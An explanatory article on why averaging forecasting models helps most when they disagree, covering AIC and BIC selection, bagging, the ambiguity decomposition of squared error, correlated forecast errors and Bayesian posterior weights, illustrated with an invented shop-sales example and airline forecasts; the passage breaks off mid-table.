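# Why averaging forecasting models helps most when the models disagree

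## Selecting a model, averaging models and bagging

Forecasters rarely have only one plausible model. Several equations may fit a series' past values about equally well and still give different predictions for next week. Model selection means picking one of these candidates by some rule and using its prediction, while model averaging means using a weighted average of all their predictions. Cui and Yang (2026) write in *Model Selection and Averaging* that selection yields a single model that people can interpret, whereas averaging makes the result less sensitive to the choice of model and can improve prediction.

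*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces averaging to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906 and noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the animal's actual weight. It credits a 1969 article by Bates and Granger with turning the idea into a field of research. The two best-known selection rules, AIC and BIC, date from the 1970s. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which averages predictions from models fitted to resampled versions of the data. Bagging is easy to confuse with model averaging, and under some conditions the two coincide.

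### One forecast from three models

Suppose a shop has recorded its sales for 151 weeks and wants to predict week 152. (The shop and its figures are invented.) Sales have averaged 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of about 21, and last week the shop sold 121. The forecaster considers three candidates:

- A constant mean, in which every week's sales equal one fixed level plus noise. It predicts 100.
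- A trend, in which the level rises by a fixed amount each week. The estimated slope is 0.08 units a week, and the prediction is 106.
- An autoregression, in which this week's sales depend on last week's. The estimates carry 14.5% of last week's departure from the mean into this week, so the prediction is 100 + 0.145 × 21, or about 103.

The constant mean is the trend with its slope set to zero, and also the autoregression with its carry-over set to zero. Statisticians therefore say it is nested in both. The trend and the autoregression are not nested in each other.

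Squared error, the usual measure of a point forecast, is the square of the difference between the outcome and the prediction. If the shop sells 110 units, the squared errors are 100 for the constant mean, 16 for the trend and 49 for the autoregression.

The logarithmic score of a forecast that gives a full probability distribution is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. Suppose two forecasters both centre a normal distribution on 100 units, one with a standard deviation of 21 and the other with 7. If 130 units sell, their squared errors are identical, but the first scores −4.98 and the second −12.05 because the score penalises false confidence. The score also links forecasting to model fitting, since the sum of a model's log scores over the weeks used to fit it is its log-likelihood, which both AIC and BIC are based on.

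### Noise, bias and estimation variance

The expected squared error of a forecast splits into three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of next week's sales that nobody could predict even if they knew the true process. Bias is the difference between the true expected sales and the model's average prediction if it were refitted to many sales histories from the same process. Estimation variance measures how much the model's predictions vary around that average because the forecaster estimates its parameters from a limited, noisy sample.

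Suppose the shop's sales really do follow a trend, with independent noise of variance 441 (21 squared). The trend model then has no bias, so its expected squared error is the noise variance plus the estimation variance, following the standard formula given in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction* (Le and Clarke, 2022). With 150 weeks of data, the estimation variance is 11.9. The constant mean has an estimation variance of 2.9 because it estimates only one level, but it misses the trend. If the true slope is 0.08, it predicts about 6 units too low, which adds a squared bias of 36, and the trend model is clearly more accurate. If the true slope is 0.02, the squared bias is only 2.3, and the constant mean has an expected squared error of 446 against the trend model's 453, even though it is the wrong model. The two models have equal expected error at a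 slope of about 0.04.

Le and Clarke point out that when there is too little data for the complexity of the truth, a simple wrong model may predict better than a complex correct one. Cui and Yang quantify this tradeoff for a sequence of nested regressions. Apart from the noise in the new observation, each parameter in the model adds σ²/n, the noise variance divided by the sample size, to the expected squared prediction error, and each component left out adds the square of its true contribution.

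Noise accounts for 441 of the 446 to 480 points of expected squared error in these examples, and no method can remove it. Selection and averaging can only reduce the remaining 5 to 39 points.

### AIC and BIC

The forecaster doesn't know the true slope and so cannot do this sum directly. Information criteria are a substitute computed from the data. Write k for the number of estimated parameters, n for the number of observations, log for the natural logarithm and ℓ for the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. Then

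AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

BIC = k log n − 2ℓ

and the forecaster selects the candidate with the lowest value. Some authors reverse the signs and look for the highest, among them Schorning, Bornkamp and colleagues (2015), in *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies*, who compared these methods for choosing drug doses.

The penalties in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) have different origins. A model's log-likelihood overstates how well the model will do on new data because it is calculated on the data used to fit the model. Schorning and colleagues show that for a correct model the overstatement is roughly one unit per parameter, and AIC subtracts that amount. BIC approximates how probable the observed data are under each model as a whole, keeping only the terms that grow with the sample size.

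*RobustiPy*, which describes a software library for comparing many model specifications, warns that the criteria are comparable only between models fitted to the same response and sample, with the same likelihood family. An autoregression can't be fitted to week 1 because there is no previous week, so the shop uses that week only as a starting value and fits all three candidates to the remaining 150 weeks.

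| Candidate | k | ℓ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 2 | −672.0 | 1348.0 | 1354.0 |
| Trend | 3 | −670.0 | 1346.0 | 1355.0 |
| Autoregression | 3 | −670.4 | 1346.8 | 1355.8 |

The noise variance counts as a parameter in each model. AIC selects the trend and BIC the constant mean because they set different thresholds for the likelihood-ratio statistic, λ, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the smaller to the larger of two nested models. *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* (Sutherland, Hare and colleagues, 2023) works through the algebra for AIC. When the larger model has one extra parameter, its AIC minus that of the smaller is 2 − λ, so AIC favours the larger model whenever λ exceeds 2. For BIC the difference is log n − λ, so the threshold is log n, which is 5.01 at n = 150. The trend's λ over the constant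 mean is 4.0, between the two thresholds.

These thresholds determine how often each rule admits a useless parameter. In large samples, λ for such a parameter follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 2 with probability 15.7% and 5.01 with probability 2.5%. Sutherland and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 150 observations with one real influence and one irrelevant variable, and the model containing both had the lowest AIC in 12.8% of them. In simulations by Schorning and colleagues with up to 150,000 observations, AIC's rate of choosing a needlessly complex curve settled at 15.7%, while BIC's went to zero. But when the more complex curve was the true one, AIC found it at smaller sample sizes than BIC did. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) treats AIC and BIC as representatives of two classes of criteria, and distinguishes identifying the best model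 from predicting well.

### Averaging and where the weights come from

A model average replaces the choice with a sum:

averaged prediction = w₁ × prediction₁ + w₂ × prediction₂ + w₃ × prediction₃

Le and Clarke give the generic form of a model average as a weighted sum of the candidate models' predictions, usually with non-negative weights that sum to one. Model selection is the special case in which one candidate has weight one and the others have weight zero.

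Equal weights are the simplest and give the shop a forecast of 103. They don't depend on each model's past accuracy, yet Wang and colleagues report that across decades of studies more elaborate schemes have often failed to beat them. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. One advantage of equal weights is that nobody has to estimate them, so they add no estimation error.

Posterior weights are the candidates' probabilities given the data, calculated with Bayes' theorem, and averaging with them is called Bayesian model averaging. Criterion-based weights are proportional to exp(−AIC/2) or exp(−BIC/2) and sum to 1. For the shop, the AIC weights are 49% for the trend, 33% for the autoregression and 18% for the constant mean, which gives a forecast of 103.9. The BIC weights are 30%, 20% and 50%, which gives 102.4. Schorning and colleagues note that BIC weights approximate posterior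 weights. The approximation assumes that the candidates were equally probable before the data were seen.

Stacking weights the models so that their averaged prediction does best on data held out from fitting. Clarke (2003) points out in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* that these weights come from cross-validation and are not probabilities.

The two selection rules produced forecasts of 106 and 100 units for the shop. Using the same criteria to weight the models produced 103.9 and 102.4, so averaging reduced the difference between the AIC and BIC forecasts from 6 units to 1.5.

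### The bootstrap and bagging

Selection can also make forecasts discontinuous. If we leave out the autoregression and the evidence for a trend grows slowly, a forecaster who follows AIC switches models as λ passes 2, and a tiny change in the data moves the forecast by about 4 units. Efron (2014), in *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection*, proposed bagging to smooth such jumps.

Bagging rests on the bootstrap, a method for imitating fresh data when only one data set exists. From n observations the statistician draws n at random with replacement, so that some turn up several times and others not at all. A resample of the shop's 150 weeks contains about 95 different ones. For a time series the draw has to respect the order of events. Here each record can hold the week's number, the previous week's sales and the week's own sales, and the forecaster draws whole records. (If the noise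 itself were correlated from week to week, this would not do, and the forecaster would need to resample blocks of consecutive weeks.)

"Bagging" is short for bootstrap aggregating. Applied to the procedure "select by AIC, then predict", it runs as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample of 150 records.
2. Fit all three candidates to the resample and compute their AICs.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest AIC and drop the other two.
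4. Predict week 152 from the kept model, with the parameters just estimated and the actual sales of week 151.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times. Breiman used 25 or 50 resamples, Schorning and colleagues 500.
6. Average the resulting predictions. (Schorning and colleagues took the median.)

Bagging differs most clearly from model averaging when it involves no model selection. If the forecaster bags the trend model alone, every resample yields another trend with a slightly different slope, and the average of these is still a forecast from one model. Le and Clarke likewise describe bagging as re-using the data with only one model. Resampling cannot add the information about last week that the autoregression uses.

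If model selection is repeated for each resample, different models can be selected. Suppose that the trend is selected in half of the resamples and predicts 107 on average, the autoregression is selected in 30% and predicts 104, and the constant mean is selected in 20% and predicts 100. The bagged forecast is 0.5 × 107 + 0.3 × 104 + 0.2 × 100 = 104.7, which is a model average weighted by selection frequency. In *Comment*, a response printed with Efron's article, Gelman and Vehtari also interpret the bagging there as averaging over different models. However, each prediction in the sum is an average over only the resamples in which its model was selected, so it can differ from the model's original prediction. The trend tends to be selected when the resampled slope is steep, which is why the example uses 107 for it instead of 106.

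Selection frequencies also differ from criterion-based weights. Schorning and colleagues computed both for a trial of a drug for chronic lung disease, using data on 300 patients simulated to match the published estimates. Their five candidate models were curves relating dose to effect.

| Dose-response curve | AIC weight | Share of resamples chosen by AIC | BIC weight | Share of resamples chosen by BIC |
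|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15% | 26% | 58% | 64% |
| Quadratic | 30% | 36% | 19% | 17% |
| Emax (rises, then levels off) | 36% | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| Sigmoid Emax (S-shaped) | 13% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Separate mean for each dose | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The row for the S-shaped curve shows how model weights and selection frequencies can differ. This curve contains the Emax curve as a special case, has one more parameter and fits these data almost no better, so its AIC is worse by nearly the full penalty of 2. A model whose AIC is worse by 2 still gets exp(−1), or 37%, of its rival's weight, which is why the S-shaped curve has a weight of 13%. Selection frequencies count only how often a model ranks first, and the S-shaped curve almost never did.

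### Three claims

The claim that averaging helps most when the candidate models' predictions differ is in tension with the claim that posterior weights find the better model as data accumulate. Models that predict very different things are also the ones that data can tell apart soonest, and once the data have done so, there is little left to average.

The last claim is that bagging adds little to AIC and BIC because they are stable selection rules, meaning that their predictions change little when the data change a little. Breiman agreed that bagging helps only when a procedure is unstable. But he listed variable selection in linear regression among the unstable procedures, and forecasters use AIC and BIC for that kind of selection.

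## How disagreement between models lowers the error of their average

For every prediction, the squared error of a model average equals the weighted mean of the members' squared errors minus their disagreement, which is the weighted mean squared distance of their predictions from the average. Averaging therefore improves most on the members' mean error when their predictions differ most. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for neural networks and noted that the theory holds for any other type of method. They called the disagreement "ambiguity".

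### The identity and its proof

Write y for the outcome, fᵢ for the prediction of model i, wᵢ for its weight and f̄ for the weighted average of the predictions. Each model's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now multiply by wᵢ and add up over the models. The last term is the same for every model and the weights sum to one, so it comes through unchanged:

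Σwᵢ(fᵢ − y)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − y)Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)²

The middle term vanishes because Σwᵢfᵢ is f̄ by definition and Σwᵢf̄ is f̄ as well. Moving the disagreement to the other side leaves

(f̄ − y)² = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − disagreement

The proof requires only squared error, an arithmetic average and weights that sum to one. It holds wherever the models came from and whether or not any of them is correct. If the weights are also non-negative, disagreement cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the weighted mean of the models' squared errors.

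In the shop example, 110 units sold, and the three models' squared errors were 100, 16 and 49, with a mean of 55. Their predictions lie 3, 3 and 0 units from the average of 103, so the disagreement is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6, and the average has a squared error of 55 − 6 = 49. Picking one of the three models at random would have given an expected squared error of 55, though the trend model's was only 16.

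A forecaster can calculate the disagreement in advance because it does not depend on the outcome y. The members' mean squared error must be at least as large as the disagreement, because the left side of the identity cannot be negative. If the disagreement for next week is 50, the models' mean squared error next week will be at least 50. Wide disagreement therefore means that the members have large errors on average, even though it benefits their average forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby used this lower bound to decide which data to collect. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave, adding one example at a time, and chose each new example as the point among 800 random candidates where the networks disagreed most. These ensembles were significantly more accurate than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples.

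### Beating the mean member and beating the best one

Suppose the truth is 10 and a forecaster averages two predictions with equal weights.

| Forecasts | Members' squared errors | Mean member error | Disagreement | Average forecast | Its squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 and 18 | 4 and 64 | 34 | 9 | 15 | 25 |

The two models disagree by the same amount in each pair, and in each pair the average forecast's error is 9 lower than the models' mean error. However, the average forecast has a lower error than the better model only in the first pair. In the second pair, the better model has an error of 4 and the average forecast has an error of 25.

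The identity therefore guarantees an improvement on the average member but not on the best one. The average forecast beats the best member if and only if the disagreement exceeds the gap between the members' mean error and the best member's error. That gap is 6 for the first pair and 30 for the second.

On a single occasion, the equal-weight average of two forecasts is more accurate than both only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, errors of −1 and +3 average to +1, which is no closer to the truth than the first forecast. Wang and colleagues note that the forecasts being combined rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters usually build them with similar methods from overlapping information.

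The average is more likely to do well over many forecasts, because the model that is closer one month may be further off the next. In the example that founded the field, Bates and Granger averaged two sets of monthly forecasts of the passenger miles flown by airlines in 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which extrapolates from past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other from a Box–Jenkins model, a more general relative of the shop's autoregression. Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the errors in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The mean squared errors were 196 for smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for the equal-weight average. These figures imply a disagreement of 42, the difference between 150 and 192, the mean of the two models' errors.

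Smoothing was more accurate in seven months of the year and Box–Jenkins in four, with one tie. The average was more accurate than both models only in February and July, but its error over the whole year was 20% lower than the better model's.

This well-known example depends heavily on one month. In July, smoothing predicted 24 too many and Box–Jenkins 10 too few, so their average was 7 too many. July accounted for 57% of the year's disagreement between the two models. Without it, the average's mean squared error is 159, only slightly lower than smoothing's 162.

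### How correlated errors limit the gain

One year's figures can't show what averaging gains in the long run. For that, Bates and Granger treated the errors as random. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation r, and put weight w on the first. The average's error is w times the first error plus (1 − w) times the second, and its variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂

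The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* prove the formula by squaring the averaged error and taking expectations term by term. If both variances equal σ² and both weights are one half, it becomes σ²/4 + σ²/4 + rσ²/2, or

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + r)/2

The identity gives the same answer. The expected disagreement between two such forecasts is σ²(1 − r)/2, and subtracting that from σ² leaves σ²(1 + r)/2.

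More models help only up to a point. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, shows that the error variance of an equal-weight average of N unbiased forecasts is

(1/N) × mean variance + ((N − 1)/N) × mean covariance

The variance of an average of ten forecasts is one tenth of their mean variance plus nine tenths of the mean covariance between pairs. If every forecast has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average's variance falls towards rσ² as the number of forecasts N grows, but never below it. The table gives the average's variance as a share of a single model's variance.

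| Error correlation r | Two models | Ten models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 95% |

When the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.95, averaging the forecasts lowers the mean squared error by 2.5%, half the most that averaging any number of such models could achieve. In the airline data the correlation was 0.56 (calculated without subtracting the mean errors), so averaging the two forecasts reduces the mean squared error to (1 + 0.56)/2 = 78% of the individual models' average of 192, which is again 150.

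Negatively correlated errors would lower the error of the average further, and the errors of two forecasts would cancel completely if they had equal variances and a correlation of −1. Käso explains that forecasters seldom see negative correlation because they tend to use similar models and data, which leads to similar errors. There is also a mathematical limit, because the mean correlation among the errors of N forecasts with equal variances cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.11 for ten forecasts.

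A forecaster can look for models that go wrong for different reasons. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001), a reprint of their 1969 article, Bates and Granger observe that a discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. One forecast may use variables or information that the other does not, as the shop's autoregression uses last week's sales and the trend does not. Or the two may assume different forms for the same relationship, such as a straight trend and a curved one. Bates and Granger warn that the combined forecast does not necessarily improve on the better of the two, especially in the second case.

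### Two models of unequal accuracy

How much worse can the second model be before an equal-weight average loses to the first? Let σ₁ be the smaller standard deviation and write k for σ₂/σ₁. The average beats the better model when

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂)/4 < σ₁²

Dividing by σ₁² and rearranging gives k² + 2rk < 3, which holds when

k < √(r² + 3) − r

At r = −1 the limit is k = 3, the same factor of three that applied to a single pair of forecasts on opposite sides of the truth. The limit falls quickly as the correlation rises.

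The forecaster can also give the worse model less weight. The weight on the better model that minimises the variance formula is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and with this weight the average is never worse than the better model. However, the worse model gets a positive weight only if r is less than σ₁/σ₂. Beyond that point the formula gives it a negative weight, and a forecaster who keeps weights non-negative should leave it out.

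| Error correlation r | Equal weights beat the better model if the worse one's variance is less than | Some positive weight on the worse model helps if its variance is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times the better one's | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.70 times | 4 times |
| 0.95 | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |

The mean squared errors of the two airline models were only 4% apart, well inside these limits. The best weights for that year were 47% on smoothing and 53% on Box–Jenkins, which would have lowered the average's error from 150.0 to 149.9. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate these weights from past errors.

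### Errors that the models share

Disagreement and error correlation are related but different. The forecasts 12 and 18 in the earlier example are the forecasts 8 and 14 with 4 added to each. Adding 4 leaves the disagreement at 9, since the distance between the predictions hasn't changed, but it raises the average's squared error from 1 to 25. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels any error common to all the models, so a forecaster can't detect that error from the spread of predictions.

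The size of the disagreement also does not determine the correlation between the models' errors. Two models with error variance 100 and correlation 0.95 have an expected disagreement of 2.5, and so do two models with error variance 10 and correlation 0.5. Averaging reduces the error variance by 2.5 in both cases, which is 2.5% of the original variance for the first pair and 25% for the second.

The most common shared error is the noise in the outcome itself. The shop's constant mean and trend models are equally accurate when the true slope is about 0.04. Each then has an expected squared error of 452.9, of which 441 is noise and 11.9 is bias or estimation variance. The expected disagreement between them is 4.5, so an equal-weight average has an expected squared error of 448.4. The models' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.98, and averaging removes only 1% of the total expected squared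 error, but it removes 38% of the 11.9 that a forecaster can influence. High correlations between forecast errors can therefore mean that the models are alike or that the series is noisy.

Bias is the other shared error. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, set out a formula that includes it, which they credit to Ueda and Nakano (1996). Leaving noise aside, an equal-weight average of M models has

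expected squared error = (mean bias)² + (1/M) × mean variance + (1 − 1/M) × mean covariance

(They point out that an equivalent formula appears in Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory, where it describes how holding several assets reduces risk.) The first term is the square of the models' mean bias, so biases of opposite sign offset each other. The average of two models with biases of +3 and −3 has no bias. If both models have a bias of +3, their average has a squared bias of 9, and averaging a thousand such models would not reduce it.

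Both airline models' forecasts were too high in every month from September to December 1953, so averaging them could do little to reduce the error. Liu and Vasnev found that the average's errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. When they added half of the previous month's error to each new combined forecast, the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103. This 31% reduction was larger than the 20% reduction from averaging. They chose the factor of one half for simplicity and applied it to the same twelve months in which they had noticed the pattern, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data.

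In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) work out when averaging can reduce bias. If all the members belong to one family and differ only through chance in their training, they share the same bias and averaging leaves it unchanged. If they come from different families, their expected predictions differ, and the average's bias is smaller than the mean of the members' biases. In an experiment with California house prices, they bagged decision trees, which are models that predict by a series of yes-or-no splits on the data. Averaging thirty trees of unlimited depth removed nearly all of the variance but none of the bias, which accounted for about 0.28 of the remaining mean squared error of 0.30.

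### Other ways of scoring a forecast

Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite Krogh and Vedelsby's identity as the reason all ensembles work, although it applies only to squared error with an arithmetic mean. Under absolute error, the amount of disagreement doesn't determine how much averaging helps. If the true value is 10, the forecasts 8 and 14 have a mean absolute error of 3, and their average has an error of 1. The forecasts 12 and 18 have a mean absolute error of 5, and their average also has an error of 5. The forecasts in each pair differ by 6, but averaging reduces the error only for the first pair.

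The log score has an exact counterpart, provided that the forecaster pools the distributions by a geometric mean. To do this, one multiplies the members' densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and divides by a constant Z so that the result integrates to one. Taking logarithms at the actual outcome gives

log score of the pool = mean log score of the members − log Z

The weighted geometric mean of some numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so Z is at most one and −log Z is never negative. −log Z is zero only if all the members give the same distribution. It equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool to the members, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is the log-score version of disagreement, and like the original it doesn't depend on the outcome. *Combining Predictors* describes an ensemble method based on this decomposition,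 which its author developed with Krogh.

For two normal forecasts with the same standard deviation s, the gain is the ordinary disagreement divided by 2s². The shop's constant mean and trend forecasts are 6 units apart, so their disagreement is 9. With s = 21, the pool gains 9/882, or about 0.01, in log score. As before, the gain is small because the noise is large compared with the distance between the predictions.

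Forecasters more often average the probabilities, as Bayesian model averaging does. The log score of this average is still at least as good as the mean of the members' log scores, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. Suppose two forecasters give rain probabilities of 90% and 30%. The geometric pool gives 66%, and its log score exceeds the mean of their log scores by 0.24 whether it rains or not. The arithmetic average gives 60% and gains 0.14 if it rains and 0.41 if it stays dry. Neither method is better in general.

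Wood and colleagues extend the exact result to the whole family of Bregman divergences. Each of these losses is the gap, at the outcome, between a convex function and its tangent drawn at the prediction. For the convex function x² the gap is squared error. For every loss in the family they prove that, apart from noise,

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected disagreement, measured with the loss in question. The price is that each loss dictates its own way of averaging: the arithmetic mean for squared error, the geometric mean for the Poisson loss used with counts, the harmonic mean for a loss called Itakura–Saito.

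Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decompositions for Classification with Applications in Active Learning*, keep the arithmetic mean and let the measure of disagreement vary instead. For any smooth loss, the members' mean loss minus the loss of their average equals half the weighted mean of the members' squared distances from that average. Each squared distance is first multiplied by the loss's curvature at some point between the member and the average. Squared error has a constant curvature of 2, so the formula reduces to the original identity. A smooth convex loss never has negative curvature, so the average's loss is never higher than the members' mean loss.

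The guarantee fails when forecasts are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose three models vote on whether sales will rise. If two are right and one is wrong, their mean error rate is one third, but the majority vote is right. If one is right and two are wrong, their mean error rate is two thirds, and the majority vote is wrong. The models disagree equally in both cases, but disagreement lowers the error in the first and raises it in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that, under this scoring, the effect of disagreement always depends on the outcome, however the votes are combined.

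### Disagreement bought with accuracy

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but in the sentence before it they state a condition that the members' own errors must not increase. It is easy to make networks disagree without meeting this condition, and doing so is often harmful.

Suppose two models predict 8 and 14, and the true value is 10. Adding a third model that predicts 26 raises their disagreement, measured as the variance of the forecasts, from 9 to 56. But it also raises the mean of the models' squared errors from 10 to 92, so the squared error of the average forecast rises from 1 to 36. Wang and colleagues likewise report that including inaccurate forecasts can make a simple average worse.

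Even a poor model can be worth adding. Suppose two models forecast 12 and 18, and the true value is 10. A third model that forecasts 3 has a squared error of 49, which is worse than the first two models' average of 34. But its forecast is too low while theirs are too high, so adding it moves the average forecast from 15 to 11 and reduces the squared error of that average from 25 to 1.

Giving a new model a small weight lowers the average's error if the new model's squared error, minus its squared distance from the current average, is less than the average's squared error. For the model that predicts 26, the difference is 256 − 225 = 31, which is more than the average's squared error of 1, so adding it raises the error. For the model that predicts 3, the difference is 49 − 144 = −95, which is less than 25, so adding it lowers the error. Krogh and Vedelsby show that, under the best weights,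 this difference must be the same for every model that gets any weight. They add that a model may be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

Adding independent random noise to models' predictions makes them disagree more, but it also raises the error of their average. Take two unbiased models with independent errors of variance 10. Their expected disagreement is 5, and so is the expected squared error of their equal-weight average. Adding independent noise of variance 6 to each prediction raises disagreement to 8, the mean member error from 10 to 16, and the average's error to 8. Brown and colleagues explain this algebraically. The members' mean error and their disagreement share a term, the sum of the members' mean variance and the spread of their expected predictions. This term cancels when one subtracts disagreement from mean error, so increasing disagreement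 through this term increases the members' mean error by the same amount.

In experiments, greater disagreement did not always come with a lower ensemble error. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make five networks disagree more by withholding a different part of the 200 training examples from each, conjecturing that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. Withholding 40 examples from each network did not change the ensemble's error, and in other experiments the error rose or fell depending on the set-up. Wood and colleagues trained small and large neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed considerably more, but the ensemble of large networks was more accurate because its members were individually more accurate.

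They also found that the squared correlation between disagreement and the benefit of averaging was above 0.99 when they changed only the number of networks or trees in an ensemble. It dropped to about 0.59 when they kept ten trees and changed their depth, which alters each tree's accuracy.

Random forests show that making models more varied can improve their average even when it makes each model less reliable. They resemble bagged decision trees but add a random element to the choice of each split, which makes the trees more varied and individually less reliable. On the handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues found that a random forest did worse than bagged trees when the ensemble was small but better once it had grown. The formula from Brown and colleagues explains why. Averaging divides the members' mean variance by their number, so in a large ensemble extra variance adds little to the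 error, while a lower covariance between members reduces the error by almost its full amount. With only three models, a third of the extra variance remains.

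## How posterior weights move to the better model as data accumulate

A candidate model's posterior weight depends on how well the model has forecast the data so far. As observations accumulate, the weights usually concentrate on one model. How quickly this happens depends on how far apart the candidates' predictions are.

### Posterior weights as a record of past forecasts

Write πⱼ for the weight the forecaster gives to model j before seeing any data, and mⱼ for the probability density that model j gives to the whole data set. Bayes' theorem then gives

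posterior weight of model j = πⱼmⱼ / (π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + …)

Statisticians call mⱼ the marginal likelihood. If the model has unknown parameters, mⱼ is its likelihood averaged over the parameters' prior distribution, which describes the values the forecaster thought plausible before seeing the data. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. The posterior odds between two models are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor (Steel 2017, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*).

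The marginal likelihood looks like a measure of fit, but it is also a record of forecasts. By the chain rule of probability,

mⱼ = pⱼ(y₁) × pⱼ(y₂ given y₁) × … × pⱼ(yₙ given y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the marginal likelihood is the density the model assigned to one observation given only the earlier ones. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, write this one-step-ahead density as an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by how plausible they are given the earlier data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log scores, so the log of the Bayes factor is the difference between two models' total log scores. Unlike the log-likelihood in AIC and BIC, the marginal likelihood needs no added penalty for complexity, because each forecast uses only data from before its outcome.

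When 130 units sold in the first section's example, the forecaster with a standard deviation of 21 had a log score of −4.98 and the one with 7 had −12.05. If the two began with equal weights, the odds after that week would favor the first by exp(7.06), or about 1,170 to 1. A week when exactly 100 units sell shifts the odds toward the narrower forecast by a factor of 3, so it would take more than six such weeks to bring them back to even.

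### Two models with fixed predictions

The simplest case has two models and nothing to estimate. Both say that the data are a constant mean plus normal noise with a known standard deviation, σ, but model B's mean is d standard deviations above model A's. Suppose that A is true and that an observation lies z standard deviations above A's mean. Apart from a constant they share, A's log score is −z²/2 and B's is −(z − d)²/2. The log odds on A therefore change by

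d²/2 − dz

Since z has mean zero and variance one, each observation adds d²/2 on average, with variance d². Starting from even odds, the log odds on A after n independent observations are normal with mean nd²/2 and variance nd². (I. J. Good called this log Bayes factor the weight of evidence, as Chib and Kuffner (2016) note in *Bayes Factor Consistency*.)

Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log odds of 4.6, which the mean reaches after 9.19/d² observations. Half of all samples will still be below 99 to 1 at that point, so the table also gives the number of observations needed for 95% of samples to reach those odds.

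| Distance d between the predictions | Observations until the mean log odds reach 99 to 1 | Observations until 95% of samples reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 919 | 2,595 |
| 0.3 | 102 | 288 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 104 |
| 1 | 9 | 26 |

The shop's sales have a standard deviation of 21, so at a d of 0.5 the two models predict means 10.5 units apart, and weekly data would typically separate the models in nine months. At a d of 0.1, the means are 2.1 units apart, and separating the models would typically take almost 18 years.

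The weights can also temporarily move toward the wrong model. At d = 0.5, 6% of samples still favour model B after 37 observations. Strong evidence for the wrong model is much rarer. If A is true, the expected odds on B are 1 at every sample size, so the probability that they are at least 99 to 1 after any given number of observations is at most 1/99.

### Why the gain peaks at moderate disagreement

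Suppose the data have given the more probable model a weight of w and the other 1 − w. A forecaster's gain from averaging the two predictions, instead of using only the more probable model's, is the reduction in squared error. We measure this error in units of the noise variance and leave out the noise itself, which affects both methods equally.

Selection makes no error if the selected model is true and an error of d if the other one is. Its posterior expected squared error, meaning the expectation given the data and the weights, is (1 − w)d². The average lies (1 − w)d from the more probable model's prediction and wd from the other's, so its posterior expected squared error is

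w(1 − w)²d² + (1 − w)w²d² = w(1 − w)d²

Subtracting this from (1 − w)d² leaves

gain from averaging = (1 − w)²d²

For a fixed w, the gain grows with the square of the distance between the predictions, in line with the identity for disagreement. But a larger d also pushes w towards one. The third column of the next table shows the gain after 20 observations, with w = 1/(1 + exp(−nd²/2)), calculated from the mean log odds.

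| d | Weight w at the mean log odds | Gain at that weight | Gain averaged over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0023 | 0.0017 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0.0075 | 0.0074 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.0014 | 0.0093 |
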